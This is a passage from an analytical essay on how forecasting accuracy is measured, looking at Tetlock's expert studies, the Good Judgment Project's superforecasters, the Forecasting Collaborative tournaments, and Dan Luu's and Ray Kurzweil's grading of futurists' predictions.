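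Fixed wording also made it harder for the experts to explain away their misses, though they tried. Some said the question was flawed. Some said they were wrong only about timing, for example that Canada had not broken up yet but soon would. Others said they had made "the right mistake," because it was safer to overestimate a danger than to underestimate it. Tetlock adjusted the scores to allow for some of these defenses, and the hedgehogs still scored worse than the foxes. With vaguely worded forecasts, he would have had to argue about each case separately.

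Baselines, which are so hard to reconstruct decades later, are also easy to record in advance, for example by asking undergraduates the same questions.

### The experts who agreed and the questions they got

Tetlock questioned his experts in advance, but they were still not a random sample, because he could study only those who agreed to take part. It is unclear how they differed from those who didn't. People with a big reputation to lose might have refused, which would make the sample less representative of television pundits, though anonymity should have reassured some of them. The sample might also be more overconfident than the profession as a whole if people who were proud of their judgment were especially keen to take part.

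Anonymity also had a drawback, because it left the experts with little to gain from working hard on their answers. *Forecasting tournaments* concedes that Tetlock did not design the study to bring out their best performance. Collins suspects that many experts answered without much thought, since people filling in a survey are unlikely to build a model for every question. He considers this only a partial excuse. An expert on Russia should have had useful knowledge of Russia readily available, and a rushed survey should have made it easier for her to beat a specialist in South Africa.

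The study also measured answers to Tetlock's questions, not the predictions that experts choose to make in public. A columnist can keep quiet about subjects she doesn't understand, but she can also choose the most dramatic prediction available. We cannot determine from the 82,361 forecasts which of these habits matters more.

In Econlib's *Tackling Tetlock* (2005), the economist Bryan Caplan made the best-known objection to Tetlock's choice of questions. He pointed to a line in the methodological appendix of Tetlock's book, which says that questions had to pass the "don't bother me too often with dumb questions" test. Experts usually all agree on the questions that seem dumb to them. Caplan therefore thinks Tetlock showed that experts are overconfident on controversial questions, but not that they are wrong about the core findings of their fields.

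The answer options also help the chimp, which picks among them at random. One question offered GDP growth below 1.75 percent, between 1.75 and 3.25 percent, or above 3.25 percent. Experts get no credit for knowing roughly where growth will be, because the cutoffs are already set near plausible rates.

Caplan is right that easier questions would have made the experts look better against the chimp, but it is less clear that they would have helped against the simple rules. Suppose experts answer 45 percent of controversial questions correctly, the chimp 33 percent, and the "no change" rule 50 percent. If an equal number of questions with obvious answers were added, such as whether France will hold its next election on schedule, experts and the "no change" rule would both get 95 percent of these right, while the chimp would still get 33 percent.

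| | Controversial questions only | With the obvious ones added |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 45% | 70% |
| Chimp | 33% | 33% |
| "No change" | 50% | 72.5% |

The experts' lead over the chimp grows from 12 points to 37, but they still score below the rule. To beat it, they would need questions on which they agree that something *will* change, as economists might agree that a strict new rent cap will lead to a shortage of apartments. Caplan did not show that experts do well on such questions. In a comment on his post, the economist Robin Hanson called the idea "a fine hypothesis" and said he hoped someone would test it.

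Forecasting research normally leaves out obvious questions. The US intelligence tournament that Tetlock's Good Judgment Project later won also used questions for which reasonable probability estimates lay between 10 and 90 percent, according to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*. Leaving out obvious questions makes sense when comparing forecasters, because everyone gets them right and so they don't show who is better, but it is a poor way to measure how much of the future experts can foresee.

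### Forecasts for 25 years ahead

In 1988 and again in 1997, Tetlock asked small groups for forecasts 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. Few people expected to find any skill over 25 years, so he added these questions sporadically rather than building them into the main design. The 1988 group had 13 forecasters. Four counted as nuclear proliferation specialists because they said a good portion of their careers had involved nuclear weapons or proliferation. The 1997 group had 34 forecasters, including 11 specialists on proliferation and 9 on borders and secession. To count as specialists, they had to have written on their topics. The same person could be a specialist in both.

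Each group considered 21 possible new nuclear powers, nearly all of them countries. The forecasters estimated the chance that each would officially declare that it had nuclear weapons and support the claim with at least one verifiable test explosion. The 1997 group also considered 40 possible secessions and border changes. They chose probabilities in steps of 10 percentage points, and Tetlock told them to round down to zero when they thought the probability was closer to zero than to 10 percent. As a result, 65 percent of their answers were zero.

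These are the Brier scores that Tetlock and colleagues report for the 25-year forecasts, where lower is better:

| | Nuclear weapons | Borders and secession |
|---|---|---|
| Events that happened | 5 of 42 | 9 of 40 |
| Specialists | .05 | .15 |
| Generalists | .08 | .15 |
| Forecasting the true frequency every time | .10 | .17 |
| Forecasting "no change" every time | .12 | .23 |

On nuclear weapons, the specialists clearly beat the generalists, and both beat the simple rules. The specialists' AUC fell only from 0.98 at 5 years to 0.97 at 25, while the generalists' fell from 0.93 to 0.89. The specialists were also less prone to false alarms. When they put the chance of a new nuclear power above 50 percent, they were wrong in 15 of 66 cases (23 percent), compared with 37 of 83 (45 percent) for the generalists.

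The specialists beat the "no change" rule only in the longer forecasts. At 5 years both scored .02, because only one of the 42 possible events had happened and there was almost nothing to foresee. Over longer periods the specialists' errors grew, but the rule's errors grew faster. This is a reason to be careful with the common assumption that experts always look worse over longer periods.

Border specialists had no advantage over generalists. They gave the changes that happened within 25 years an average probability of 37 percent, while generalists gave them 41 percent. Both groups gave 14 percent to changes that didn't happen. Both also forecast borders less accurately than nuclear weapons, and AUC fell from 0.86 at 5 years to 0.75 at 25, which is still well above the 0.5 expected from random guessing.

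In their reply to commentators, Tetlock and colleagues suggest that scores this high arose either because most of the questions were easy compared with those in other tournaments or because the forecasters were unusually gifted. They guess that it was some of each, so the scores may partly reflect which questions and forecasters were selected.

### How the choice of countries affects the result

Tetlock and colleagues say openly that they chose questions to give long-range forecasters a chance. They wanted questions in what they call the "Goldilocks zone," between those nobody could be expected to answer, such as who will be US president in 25 years, and those with obvious answers, such as whether Iceland will become a nuclear power.

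For the nuclear list, they chose countries with an active weapons program, an abandoned one, or a plausible ability to build a bomb. For borders, they chose disputes that an attentive newspaper reader could see or easily imagine. They also considered only topics that changed slowly, meaning that at least 5 percent but fewer than 25 percent of cases could change over 25 years.

It is unclear whether those limits refer to rates known when the experts made their forecasts or to rates observed by 2022. If the latter, the border questions barely qualified. Nine changes in 40 cases is 22.5 percent, and a tenth would have ruled the topic out by raising the rate to 25 percent. Choosing topics by their outcomes would not directly favor forecasters who were right, but it would tend to exclude periods of upheaval, when long-range forecasting is probably hardest.

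The paper also says the researchers used only exercises with at least 25 forecasters. The 1988 group had 13, so it seems to fail this rule, unless they meant both groups combined. Without the 1988 group, 21 nuclear questions would remain instead of 42, and only two events instead of five. A rule this ambiguous offers little protection against selection, even if the researchers applied it in good faith.

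The list of countries has a large effect on AUC. The 42 nuclear questions include 5 events and 37 non-events, which makes 5 × 37 = 185 pairs. An AUC of 0.89 means that generalists ranked about 165 of these correctly. Now suppose the researchers had added 158 countries that nobody suspects, such as Iceland and Fiji, and that the generalists had ranked all of them below every real event. That would add 5 × 158 = 790 pairs, all correct:

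(165 + 790) / (185 + 790) ≈ 0.98

The generalists' AUC rises from 0.89 to about 0.98, though they have learned nothing. The specialists' AUC rises from 0.97 to about 0.99, so the specialists' lead shrinks from 8 points to between 1 and 2. The generalists would actually gain slightly less, because some of them gave a real event the same zero they would give Iceland, and AUC counts a tie as half a correct pair. A reader who saw only the figures for 200 countries might still conclude that anyone can foresee nuclear proliferation.

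The researchers could also have made expertise look useless by asking only very hard questions. Their reply says that the value of expertise would have fallen close to zero if every nuclear question had been as hard as the one about Iran. Iran never declared itself a nuclear power, but the specialists gave it an average 52 percent chance of doing so within 25 years.

Tetlock and colleagues say that the specialists still win when only hard cases count, in answer to skeptics who might suspect that they won by knowing the easy cases slightly better. One of their definitions of "hard" includes only the three countries that went nuclear. That is a bad test, because a forecaster who gave every country a 100 percent chance of going nuclear would get a perfect score. Judging economists only on the crises that occurred is the same mistake. Their wider definitions are better because they add countries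 that did not go nuclear, such as Iran, Iraq and Libya.

The average forecasts in their reply allow a rough check. Of the eleven countries they list by name, these are the five that both groups thought likeliest to go nuclear within 25 years:

| | Specialists | Generalists | Went nuclear? |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 75% | 54% | Yes |
| North Korea | 72% | 52% | Yes |
| Pakistan | 71% | 51% | Yes |
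| Iran | 52% | 46% | No |
| Iraq | 37% | 49% | No |

The specialists' average forecasts have a Brier score of about .13 on these five countries, and the generalists' about .23. Saying 50 percent every time would score .25. The specialists' advantage therefore does not come only from the easy cases. The generalists' averages also put the three real nuclear powers in the top three places, as the specialists' did, but by tiny margins, with Pakistan only 2 points ahead of Iraq.

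Tetlock and colleagues compared the specialists with highly educated generalists, and they point out that a less qualified group would have made the specialists look better.

The researchers propose that people who believe in long-range forecasting and people who doubt it take turns nominating hard but fair questions for each other, so that the two sides' biases might roughly cancel out. The textbook solution would be to draw questions at random from all those that matter to a debate, but the researchers say nobody knows how to define that set. The two sides should also agree on a definition of expertise and on the baselines before they start, because otherwise the losing side can always object to them afterwards.

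### Why nuclear weapons and not borders?

Three political scientists, Daniel Treisman, Etel Solingen and Paul Poast, wrote commentaries on the 25-year results. Treisman thinks expertise is most useful when events are moderately regular, because everyone can predict very regular events and nobody can predict very irregular ones. According to Tetlock and colleagues' summary of his argument, a country needs a fairly well-defined set of conditions to build a nuclear bomb, whereas borders change for all kinds of local reasons, so a specialist on Quebec may know little about Sudan.

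This is plausible, but Treisman offered it after seeing which topic the specialists had won. To test it, researchers would have to rate new topics for regularity before collecting forecasts, then see whether specialists do best on the moderately regular ones.

Solingen suggests that the generalists did worse because of "neorealism," a view many scholars held at the time. Neorealists think that states have no higher authority to protect them, so they must protect themselves and will eventually want their own bombs. Generalists who thought this way would overestimate the risk from states with dangerous neighbors and advanced technology. Tetlock and colleagues checked eight such states, including Japan, Taiwan and Saudi Arabia. Generalists gave higher probabilities than specialists for six of them, with Germany and Iran as narrow exceptions. The researchers took this as support for Solingen's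 view.

The support looks weak. Averaged over the eight states, the generalists' forecasts were about 4 points higher than the specialists'. But they were also 4 points higher for the 12 other places that did not go nuclear, where neorealism gives no special reason for alarm, and about 20 points lower for the three countries that did go nuclear. People who knew less, and therefore stayed closer to the middle of the scale, would produce the same pattern without holding any particular theory.

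Poast objects that unconditional forecasts are less useful than conditional ones. A government might like to know that Iran has a 30 percent chance of acquiring nuclear weapons, but it would much rather know how sanctions or a military threat would change that figure. Tetlock and colleagues largely agree. An audit of unconditional forecasts can show that specialists saw a danger coming without showing that they knew what to do about it.

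### Could the specialists have been lucky?

Tetlock and colleagues raise the possibility of a fluke. If researchers compare specialists with generalists on enough topics and occasions, specialists will sometimes win by chance. With 20 independent comparisons and no real differences, the chance that at least one will be statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level is about 64 percent. Tetlock had been making such comparisons since the 1980s, and specialists had mostly done no better than generalists.

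The nuclear result passes a much stricter test, with a reported probability below 1 in 1,000. But that calculation compares the groups' scores on 126 items (42 questions at three time horizons) that are far from independent. Ten of the items count as events, and all ten come from India, Pakistan and North Korea, including five from Pakistan alone. Pakistan tested its weapons in 1998 right after India did, so the ten events arguably come from only two separate episodes. The border data have a similar problem, since three of the nine changes involve Ethiopia, two involve Russia and two involve Serbia.

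Comparing individual forecasters gives better evidence against luck. In the 1997 group, the 11 proliferation specialists outscored the 23 other forecasters by a margin that chance differences between people would not easily explain. The specialists therefore probably shared some belief or knowledge that the others lacked. It is uncertain whether it would have helped them as much if history had gone differently, because all of them were forecasting for the same few countries.

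Tetlock and colleagues examined how the specialists' advantage would have changed if history had gone differently. If Iran had acquired nuclear weapons, the advantage would have grown slightly, since the specialists had given Iran a higher probability than the generalists had. If Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Libya had then acquired them too, the gap between the groups' Brier scores would have shrunk from .03 to .02. They expect that the advantage would have disappeared quickly if the weapons had spread still further.

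The advantage was more fragile on a question about nuclear war, which Tetlock asked only in 1997. Proliferation specialists put the chance of a nuclear weapon being used in combat within ten years at 5 percent on average, and the others put it at 13 percent. No such attack occurred, so the specialists had the better score over the 10- and 25-year forecasts, .01 against .06. If one had occurred in the first ten years, they would have had the worse score, .85 against .73, and nobody knows how close the world came to such an attack.

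The authors suggest repeating the exercise from 2024 to 2049. New countries and a new period would be a much stronger test than any further analysis of the old data, as long as the researchers fix the questions and the rules for including them at the start.

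## Picking the best forecasters and testing them on new questions

Tetlock's early studies compared groups of experts, such as specialists and generalists. The Good Judgment Project, which he ran with the psychologist Barbara Mellers from 2011 to 2015, looked for outstanding individuals. Each year the project picked roughly the top 2 percent of its forecasters, called them "superforecasters," and scored them on new questions the following year. This is the best-known real example of a hold-out test in forecasting.

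### Who took part

The project was one of five university teams in a tournament run by IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) reports that thousands of volunteers made over a million forecasts about more than 500 events. One question asked who would be inaugurated as president of Russia in 2012.

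*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the first two years of the tournament. The researchers recruited volunteers through professional societies, research centers, alumni associations, science blogs and word of mouth. Volunteers needed a bachelor's degree and had to take about two hours of psychological and political tests. The first year began with 2,246 people, who were 36 years old on average and 83 percent male. Anyone who answered at least 25 questions received $150, regardless of accuracy.

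These people were not a random sample, and most were not experts in the subjects they forecast. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015), which studied 743 of them, describes them as above average in ability. This selection matters little when testing whether *some* people have foresight, but it matters a lot for conclusions about political scientists or intelligence analysts, since the top 2 percent of keen volunteers might be better or worse than the top 2 percent of either profession.

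The questions also had short horizons, staying open for 102 days on average and 418 at most. Skill at forecasting three months ahead may not carry over to forecasting 25 years ahead.

### How the top forecasters did the next year

After the first year, the researchers took the five best performers from each of 12 experimental groups and put these 60 people into five elite teams. The table gives average second-year scores for questions that were open for at least a month. The project used a version of the Brier score that adds up the squared errors for every possible answer, so scores run from 0 to 2, and a forecast of 50 percent on a yes-or-no question scores .50.

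| Second-year group | First week of a question | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | .46 | .39 | .26 |
| Alone, trained | .42 | .36 | .24 |
| Ordinary team, untrained | .38 | .32 | .16 |
| Ordinary team, trained | .40 | .28 | .16 |
| Superforecasters | .25 | .19 | .07 |

Luck in the first year can't explain the superforecasters' lead on these new questions. Testing on many questions also helps, because a single question can easily mislead. In 2011 the project asked whether a confrontation involving government forces in the South or East China Sea would kill at least one civilian by the end of the year. The best forecasters started at about 20 percent, the historical frequency, and sensibly lowered their estimates as the months passed. Then, on December 11, a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams scored a very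 poor 1.44 on that question, worse than the 1.31 of untrained people working alone.

Mellers and colleagues found no evidence that the superforecasters regressed to the mean in the second year, and *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* reports that they defied expectations of regression two years in a row. This is surprising because at least some of them must have been lucky in the year that got them chosen. AI Impacts, however, drawing on Tetlock's later book, reports some regression. About 70 percent of superforecasters kept their status from one year to the next, and the correlation between all forecasters' accuracy in consecutive years was 0.65.

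The correlation of 0.65 is hard to reconcile with 70 percent of superforecasters keeping their title. If scores followed a bell curve and correlated at 0.65, only about 27 percent of the top 2 percent would make the top 2 percent again, and the group's average lead would shrink from about 2.4 standard deviations to 1.6. Even 27 percent is far more than the 2 percent that luck would produce, so the evidence for lasting skill is strong either way. But 70 percent suggests that something else raised the superforecasters' later scores, unless the project applied a looser standard for keeping the title.

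The 0.65 figure may overstate how much of the persistence is due to the individual forecaster, because many people stayed in the same experimental condition for both years. A mediocre forecaster with training and helpful teammates could therefore do well in both.

### Separating the people from their teams

The elite teams are the obvious explanation for why the top forecasters' scores did not regress toward the mean. All 60 people chosen after the first year joined one, so the researchers had no comparison group of equally good forecasters who carried on as before. If they had kept a random half of the top performers in their old groups, the difference between the halves would have measured the effect of the elite teams. The later scores of the half that stayed would have shown how far high scores fall when nothing else changes.

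A partial substitute is to compare people who narrowly qualified with people who narrowly missed qualifying, since the two groups should be almost equally skilled. *What Makes Foreign Policy Teams Tick* used this method, called regression discontinuity, to isolate the effects of teamwork in the tournament. It also reports that more cooperative teams were more accurate, though this may be because better forecasters are easier to cooperate with.

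Superforecasters also worked much harder than everyone else. In the second year they answered 95 questions each, compared with 61 for members of ordinary teams, and made 7.8 predictions per question, compared with 1.6. Because the project averaged scores over the days a question was open, people who kept up with the news had an advantage. Superforecasters probably had other advantages too, since they were already well ahead in the first week, when there had been less time to update. A year's practice can't account for much of the gap either, because 86 percent of second-year participants had also taken part in the first year.

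It is harder to say whether the extra effort was a cause or a result of selection. Some of these people were presumably diligent already, and some may have tried harder once they had a flattering title and 11 impressive teammates. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters* concludes that superforecasters were partly discovered and partly created. That seems right, but we can't determine from the study's design how much each contributed.

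The effects of training and ordinary teamwork are easier to separate, because the researchers randomly assigned people to them in the first year. In the middle two weeks of the second year's questions, training improved scores by .03 or .04 and joining a team by .07 or .08. Superforecasters were a further .09 ahead of trained teams. That .09 combines the effects of picking good people, grouping them together and whatever made them work so hard.

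The project's most famous results also reflect how it combined forecasts. AI Impacts quotes Tetlock as saying that the project beat the official control group by 60 percent in the first year and 78 percent in the second. Those figures are for a combined forecast that gave more weight to people with good records, discounted old predictions and usually pushed the average closer to 0 or 100 percent. As with Tetlock's hedgehogs, the combined forecast can be much better than those of the individual contributors. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* makes this point about the popular claim that superforecasters beat intelligence analysts, and attributes the result to the project's best method of combining forecasts.

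Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project, takes a similar view of what makes superforecasters good. Its *Not So Fast*, a reply to claims that AI had reached parity with superforecasters, objects that the comparison used individuals working largely alone, with minimal updating. The company considers discussion and updating essential to the process. If so, some of the superforecasters' success comes from a way of working that other people could copy, rather than from rare talent.

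### Comparing people who answered different questions

Forecasters in the project chose which questions to answer, so raw averages could reward people for avoiding hard ones. Mellers and colleagues dealt with this by standardizing scores within each question:

standardized score = (forecaster's score − average score on that question) / standard deviation of scores on that question

Suppose lower scores are better, and scores average .10 with a standard deviation of .05 on an easy question and .60 with a standard deviation of .20 on a hard one. Ana answers only the easy question and scores .15, while Ben answers only the hard one and scores .50. Ana's raw score is much better, but Ben has the better standardized score, −0.5 compared with her +1.0.

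This works well if similar people answer each question. If only the strongest forecasters had attempted the hard question, Ben would be compared with much better forecasters than Ana was, and his −0.5 would understate his skill. One solution is item response theory, which comes from educational testing and estimates every question's difficulty and every person's ability together. A question counts as hard if people who do well on other questions do badly on it. *An IRT forecasting model* (Bo, Budescu and colleagues, 2017) adapted the theory to probability forecasts and applied it to the project's data.

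Scores also need a separate correction for when forecasts were made. In the second year, untrained people working alone scored .26 in the last week of a question, almost the same as the .25 that superforecasters scored in the first week. Someone who always waits until the answer is nearly known can therefore look highly skilled, and standardizing scores within questions doesn't fix this unless it also accounts for the forecast date. *Item Response Models of Probability Judgments* develops methods for comparing people who forecast at different times and on different questions.

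### The dispute over teams and training

Hauenstein and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the Role of Teams and Training in Geopolitical Forecasting*, used item response models to reanalyze the project's first two years. They treated the choice of questions and the timing of forecasts as separate from forecasting ability. When they controlled for such factors, teams and training helped much less or not at all, and in some cases seemed to do harm. They also found that traits linked to strategic answering distinguished superforecasters from other people, so it is hard to know why the superforecasters did better.

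In *Adversarial Collaboration on the Forecaster Benefits of Teams and Training*, Mellers replies that choosing questions and deciding when to submit are skills that accurate forecasters must have. She proposes that the two sides jointly run a new tournament in which everyone answers every question within the same period.

Who is right depends partly on what the forecasts are for. An investor can make money by betting only on what she understands, but an intelligence analyst can't choose easier questions. For an audit of foresight, the critics' approach seems better, at least on timing, because waiting for more news, though sensible, leaves less to foresee.

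The researchers had already checked for some of this in the original paper. The effects of training and teams remained significant after they allowed for the date of each person's first forecast and the number of updates. But teams attempted fewer questions than individuals in both years, and trained forecasters attempted fewer than untrained ones in the first year. This fits with them being choosier, though they may just have spent longer on each question.

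The evidence for training is mixed even without the critique. In the second year, its benefit was statistically significant only in the middle weeks of a question, and trained teams did slightly worse than untrained ones in the first week. Karvetski and colleagues found that training had no significant effect on accuracy among forecasters from the same tournament who were new to a season. But *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (2024) reports a later experiment that randomly assigned people either to about 30 minutes of training or to reading popular articles about forecasting. The trained group was more accurate afterwards by 0.56 standard deviations, a large effect for such short training. Training probably helps, but it would be unwise to rely on any particular figure for how much.

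None of this much weakens the finding that some people are persistently better forecasters than others. Superforecasters answered most of the available questions, so they had little chance to avoid the hard ones. In *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu found that past accuracy predicted later accuracy across two seasons of a geopolitical tournament when they accounted for how close each forecast was to the answer.

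### Social scientists against simple statistical rules

The Forecasting Collaborative, a large group of researchers, asked instead whether social scientists can, on average, predict social change. *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (Forecasting Collaborative, 2023) reports two tournaments held during the first year of the Covid-19 pandemic. They were open to any behavioral, social or data scientist who wanted to take part.

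Each team received about three years of monthly US data on 12 measures, including life satisfaction, political polarization, support for each party, and racial and gender bias. Teams chose which measures to forecast and pre-registered a prediction for every month of the coming year. In the first tournament, 86 teams submitted 359 of these year-long forecasts, about four per team. Six months later, teams could update their forecasts using new data, and other teams could join.

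The organizers compared the scientists' forecasts with those from three simple rules. One used the historical average, another assumed the measure would drift at random from its last value, and the third extended a straight-line trend.

| | First tournament | Second tournament |
|---|---|---|
| Teams | 86 | 120 |
| Forecasts | 359 | 546 |
| Measures on which scientists beat all three rules | 1 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
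| Measures on which scientists beat the rules' average performance | 3 of 12 | 7 of 12 |

The first comparison is strict because a forecaster has to beat whichever of the three rules turned out best, and nobody knew in advance which that would be. The second comparison is more lenient, but the scientists still did poorly in the first tournament. Overall, they were also no more accurate than 802 members of the public who had seen the same data, although the scientists did better on four measures, including life satisfaction and polarization.

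The choice of participants could have affected this result in either direction. An open call probably attracts people unusually interested in forecasting, which should have raised average accuracy. But about half the teams relied only on intuition or theory, and teams that used the historical data were more accurate. Teams with a member who had published on the topic also did better, though this explained less than 1 percent of the variation in accuracy.

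The timing may have mattered more. The teams made their first forecasts in spring 2020, and the pandemic disturbed many of the measures at once, so the 12 results are not independent tests. The scientists' errors were larger in the first six months than in the last six, when several measures had started to return to normal. One extraordinary year is arguably a poor test of a profession, though the simple rules were tested on the same year.

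In the first tournament, teams' accuracy in odd-numbered months correlated with their accuracy in even-numbered months at 0.88. This is weak evidence of lasting skill, because a team whose forecast of life satisfaction was too high in May was probably too high in June for the same reason. Comparing accuracy across the two tournaments is more informative, and that link was much weaker, with a typical standardized coefficient of 0.26. Only one of the first tournament's top teams was among the winners of the second. Even this was not a full hold-out test, because both tournaments covered the same measures and the second covered six of the same months.

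### Why a poor average and an excellent top group can coexist

The Forecasting Collaborative and the Good Judgment Project do not contradict each other, although someone could easily cite the first as evidence that experts can't predict and the second as evidence that people can. The studies used different people and different kinds of questions, but their results would be compatible even without those differences.

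Suppose the average forecaster exactly ties with a simple rule. If accuracy in one round correlates at 0.65 with accuracy in the next, the top 2 percent from the first round should beat the rule by about 1.6 standard deviations in the second. If the correlation is only 0.26, they should beat it by about 0.6. The average forecaster ties with the rule in both cases, so we can't tell from the average which correlation is right.

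The Good Judgment Project's data support different conclusions depending on which forecasters are examined. According to AI Impacts, spreading the probability evenly over all the possible answers would have scored .53 on one set of the project's questions, where lower scores are better. Untrained volunteers working alone scored .46 in the first week of a question, so one could fairly report that ordinary people barely beat guessing. Superforecasters scored .25, so one could also report that the best forecasters had less than half the error of guessing.

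But beating a guess is a weak test. Mellers and colleagues compared their forecasters with one another and did not report how they would have done against a rule like "no change," which had beaten most of Tetlock's earlier experts. The Forecasting Collaborative did compare its teams with demanding rules, but with only about four forecasts per team, it had little chance of identifying any exceptional team. To find out whether some field experts have foresight, researchers would need to combine the two designs by scoring many specialists on many questions, picking the best, and testing them against simple rules on new questions without changing how they work.

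## Futurists chosen by fame or from memory

Tetlock and the Good Judgment Project collected forecasts in advance, but anyone auditing forecasts made 20 or 50 years ahead usually has to rely on old books and decide whose to read. In 2022, the programmer Dan Luu graded old predictions to find out which prediction methods had worked. He wanted forecasters someone else had chosen, so he started with Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists.

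### Eight futurists from Wikipedia's list

Luu dropped six of the people on the list. The physicist Stephen Hawking had mostly given advice, for example that humans should settle other planets, and his predictions were generally too far in the future to grade. Luu found little from the musician Laurie Anderson except song lyrics that supposedly foresaw the September 11 attacks. He couldn't easily find English-language predictions by Thorkil Kristensen, and he thought John Zerzan was calling for political change rather than predicting it. The other two, Arthur Harkins and David Sears, were too obscure to have a lasting Wikipedia page.

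That left eight futurists, only three of whom had made enough checkable predictions for a meaningful hit rate.

| Futurist | What Luu graded | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Patrick Dixon | The opening of *Futurewise* (1998) | 8 of 79 (10%) |
| Ray Kurzweil | A list of his predictions on Wikipedia | 4 of 59 (7%) |
| Michio Kaku | The first part of *Visions* (1997) | 3% |

Of the other five, Jacque Fresco and Gerard O'Neill wrote mostly about the distant future, and Alvin Toffler and John Naisbitt usually made predictions too vague to grade. Luu relied on a single interview with Buckminster Fuller, in which Fuller predicted that we would be able to send people by radio. Luu found no correct predictions among the few he could check from Fresco, O'Neill and Fuller.

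Luu graded predictions as written. A near miss counted as a miss, and a prediction with two parts failed if either part did. He was more generous about reasoning, and gave Dixon credit for predicting that software would always have bugs, although Dixon thought the cause would be programmers constantly rewriting their code for new chips. Luu wrote some form of "yes" at least ten times in his notes on Dixon, which would make the hit rate 13 percent instead of 10 percent.

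The choice of what to grade probably matters more. Luu read Kaku's book from the beginning and stopped somewhere in the middle, to avoid cherry-picking. He skipped everything Kaku said "may" happen, because such a statement can't be wrong. Kaku's entire score comes from half credit for one prediction, so Luu must have graded only about 17. With Dixon, he also skipped several predictions he thought were too easy, such as that large institutions would continue to win and lose fortunes in volatile markets. If Luu had included 20 more such predictions and marked them all correct, Dixon would have scored 28 percent.

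It is unclear which way fame biased the results. Futurists whose predictions come true should find it easier to become famous, which would make the people on Wikipedia's list better than futurists in general. But Luu points out that someone can also become a renowned futurist by making 500 predictions, getting 20 right, and talking only about those 20. Fame would then depend on the number of correct predictions, even if only 4 percent were correct.

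We can therefore learn something from this part of the audit about futurists with large audiences, and little about typical experts. Luu didn't choose the names, so nobody can accuse him of searching for failures. But he has real hit rates for only three people, graded them alone, and had no baseline for how hard the predictions were. Readers probably should not have taken these three futurists' concrete predictions literally. Luu thought Dixon was much better on the big picture than the others, so a reader who wanted only a general sense of direction might have done better with him.

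### Adding accurate predictors from memory

Luu had hoped to compare methods that worked with methods that didn't, but nobody on the list had a good record. So he added people he remembered as accurate, and warned that this "introduces quite a few potential biases."

One was Steve Yegge, a programmer who in 2004 published nine predictions about computing, mostly for the next five to ten years. Luu gave him 4.5 out of 9 as written, and 7 or 8 if being roughly right was enough. Another was Bryan Caplan, the critic of Tetlock's questions, who reports winning all 23 of his settled public bets. Luu also included Bill Gates and other Microsoft leaders, whose memos from the 1990s became public through a court case. The memos included too few dates to be scored, but Luu thought their picture of the future was about as accurate as Yegge's and more ambitious.

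Caplan's perfect record mostly shows that he is good at choosing bets. Someone who accepts only bets with a 97 percent chance of winning has about an even chance of winning 23 in a row. Caplan waits for people to say something unrealistic and then offers to bet against it. He was also lucky at least once. In 2008 he bet that no large country would leave the European Union before 2020, and Britain left a month after the deadline. Still, most of his bets were at even odds, so somebody was willing to risk money on the opposite outcome. This provides a baseline that the futurists' predictions lack. Luu adds that Caplan's method would never predict a big change until the change was already very likely, so we can't learn much from it about what the future will look like.

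Yegge's score is more interesting, but nine predictions are not many. If people who publish such lists got only 10 percent of their predictions right, as Dixon did, each would have less than a 1 percent chance of getting at least four out of nine. But if Luu had come across 100 such lists over the years, there would be about a 57 percent chance that at least one did that well, and he would probably remember that one.

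Luu replies that Yegge continued to be accurate after Luu first noticed him, which amounts to an informal hold-out test. Luu also sampled some of Yegge's other old posts and found a similar success rate. He gives no count for either set, and some of the later predictions were in confidential posts inside Google. His evidence makes luck a less likely explanation for Yegge's record, but other people can't check it.

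From the two groups, Luu concludes that good predictors know their subject deeply and learn from their mistakes, while bad ones apply a few big ideas to subjects they barely understand. But he chose the good predictors because they had been accurate, so the comparison was certain to show a difference in accuracy. To learn whether deep knowledge causes accuracy, he would also need to know how many knowledgeable people were wrong. He mentions one, Steve Ballmer of Microsoft, who said that the iPhone had no chance of gaining significant market share, though Luu thinks Ballmer had information as good as the company's leaders had a decade earlier. If Luu had drawn technology executives at random, he might have found many others like Ballmer.

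The groups also differed in what they forecast and how far ahead. Yegge forecast his own industry over five to ten years, while Kaku wrote about computing, biology and much else, often more than 20 years ahead. Luu also already knew who had been right when he judged how well each person understood the subject.

Luu took the useful precaution of avoiding other people's evaluations of forecasting methods until he had written 98 percent of his essay, and then found that he mostly agreed with Tetlock. Tetlock's finding that hedgehogs do worse than foxes is better evidence than Luu's against relying on big ideas, because Tetlock did not choose either group for its accuracy. Tetlock's early studies give less support to the claim about deep knowledge, because specialists did about as well as experts from other fields. Luu suggests that his predictors had an easier task, because they were often judging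 whether a trend in their industry would continue.

### How Kurzweil scored himself

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who became a director of engineering at Google, is the best test of how much the method of counting matters, because several people have graded his predictions. In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) reviewed the 147 predictions for 2009 that he had made in *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He marked 115 as entirely correct, 12 as "essentially correct," 17 as partially correct and 3 as wrong. The first two categories total 127, or 86 percent.

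He didn't select predictions by whether they came true, because he graded every prediction he counted for that year. He complains, with some justice, that his critics did worse. One listed three of his correct predictions and five supposedly false ones, and ignored nearly all the rest.

But he marked himself very generously. He had predicted that personal computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry," and marked this correct partly because one company sold jackets with up to 24 hidden pockets for gadgets. He marked the prediction that people would typically have at least a dozen networked computers on and around their bodies as essentially correct, after counting the printer on a person's desk. He gave himself "partially correct" for predicting that most text would come from speech recognition, while admitting that most did not.

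Kurzweil was also lenient about dates. He called a prediction "essentially correct" if he expected it to come true within a year or a couple of years. He argues that critics had thought he was wrong by decades or centuries, so a small delay hardly matters. That is reasonable for someone with a broad vision of the future, but he also says he took up prediction because inventors mostly fail through bad timing. The dates matter less than the generous readings, since he would still have scored 78 percent without the 12 late predictions.

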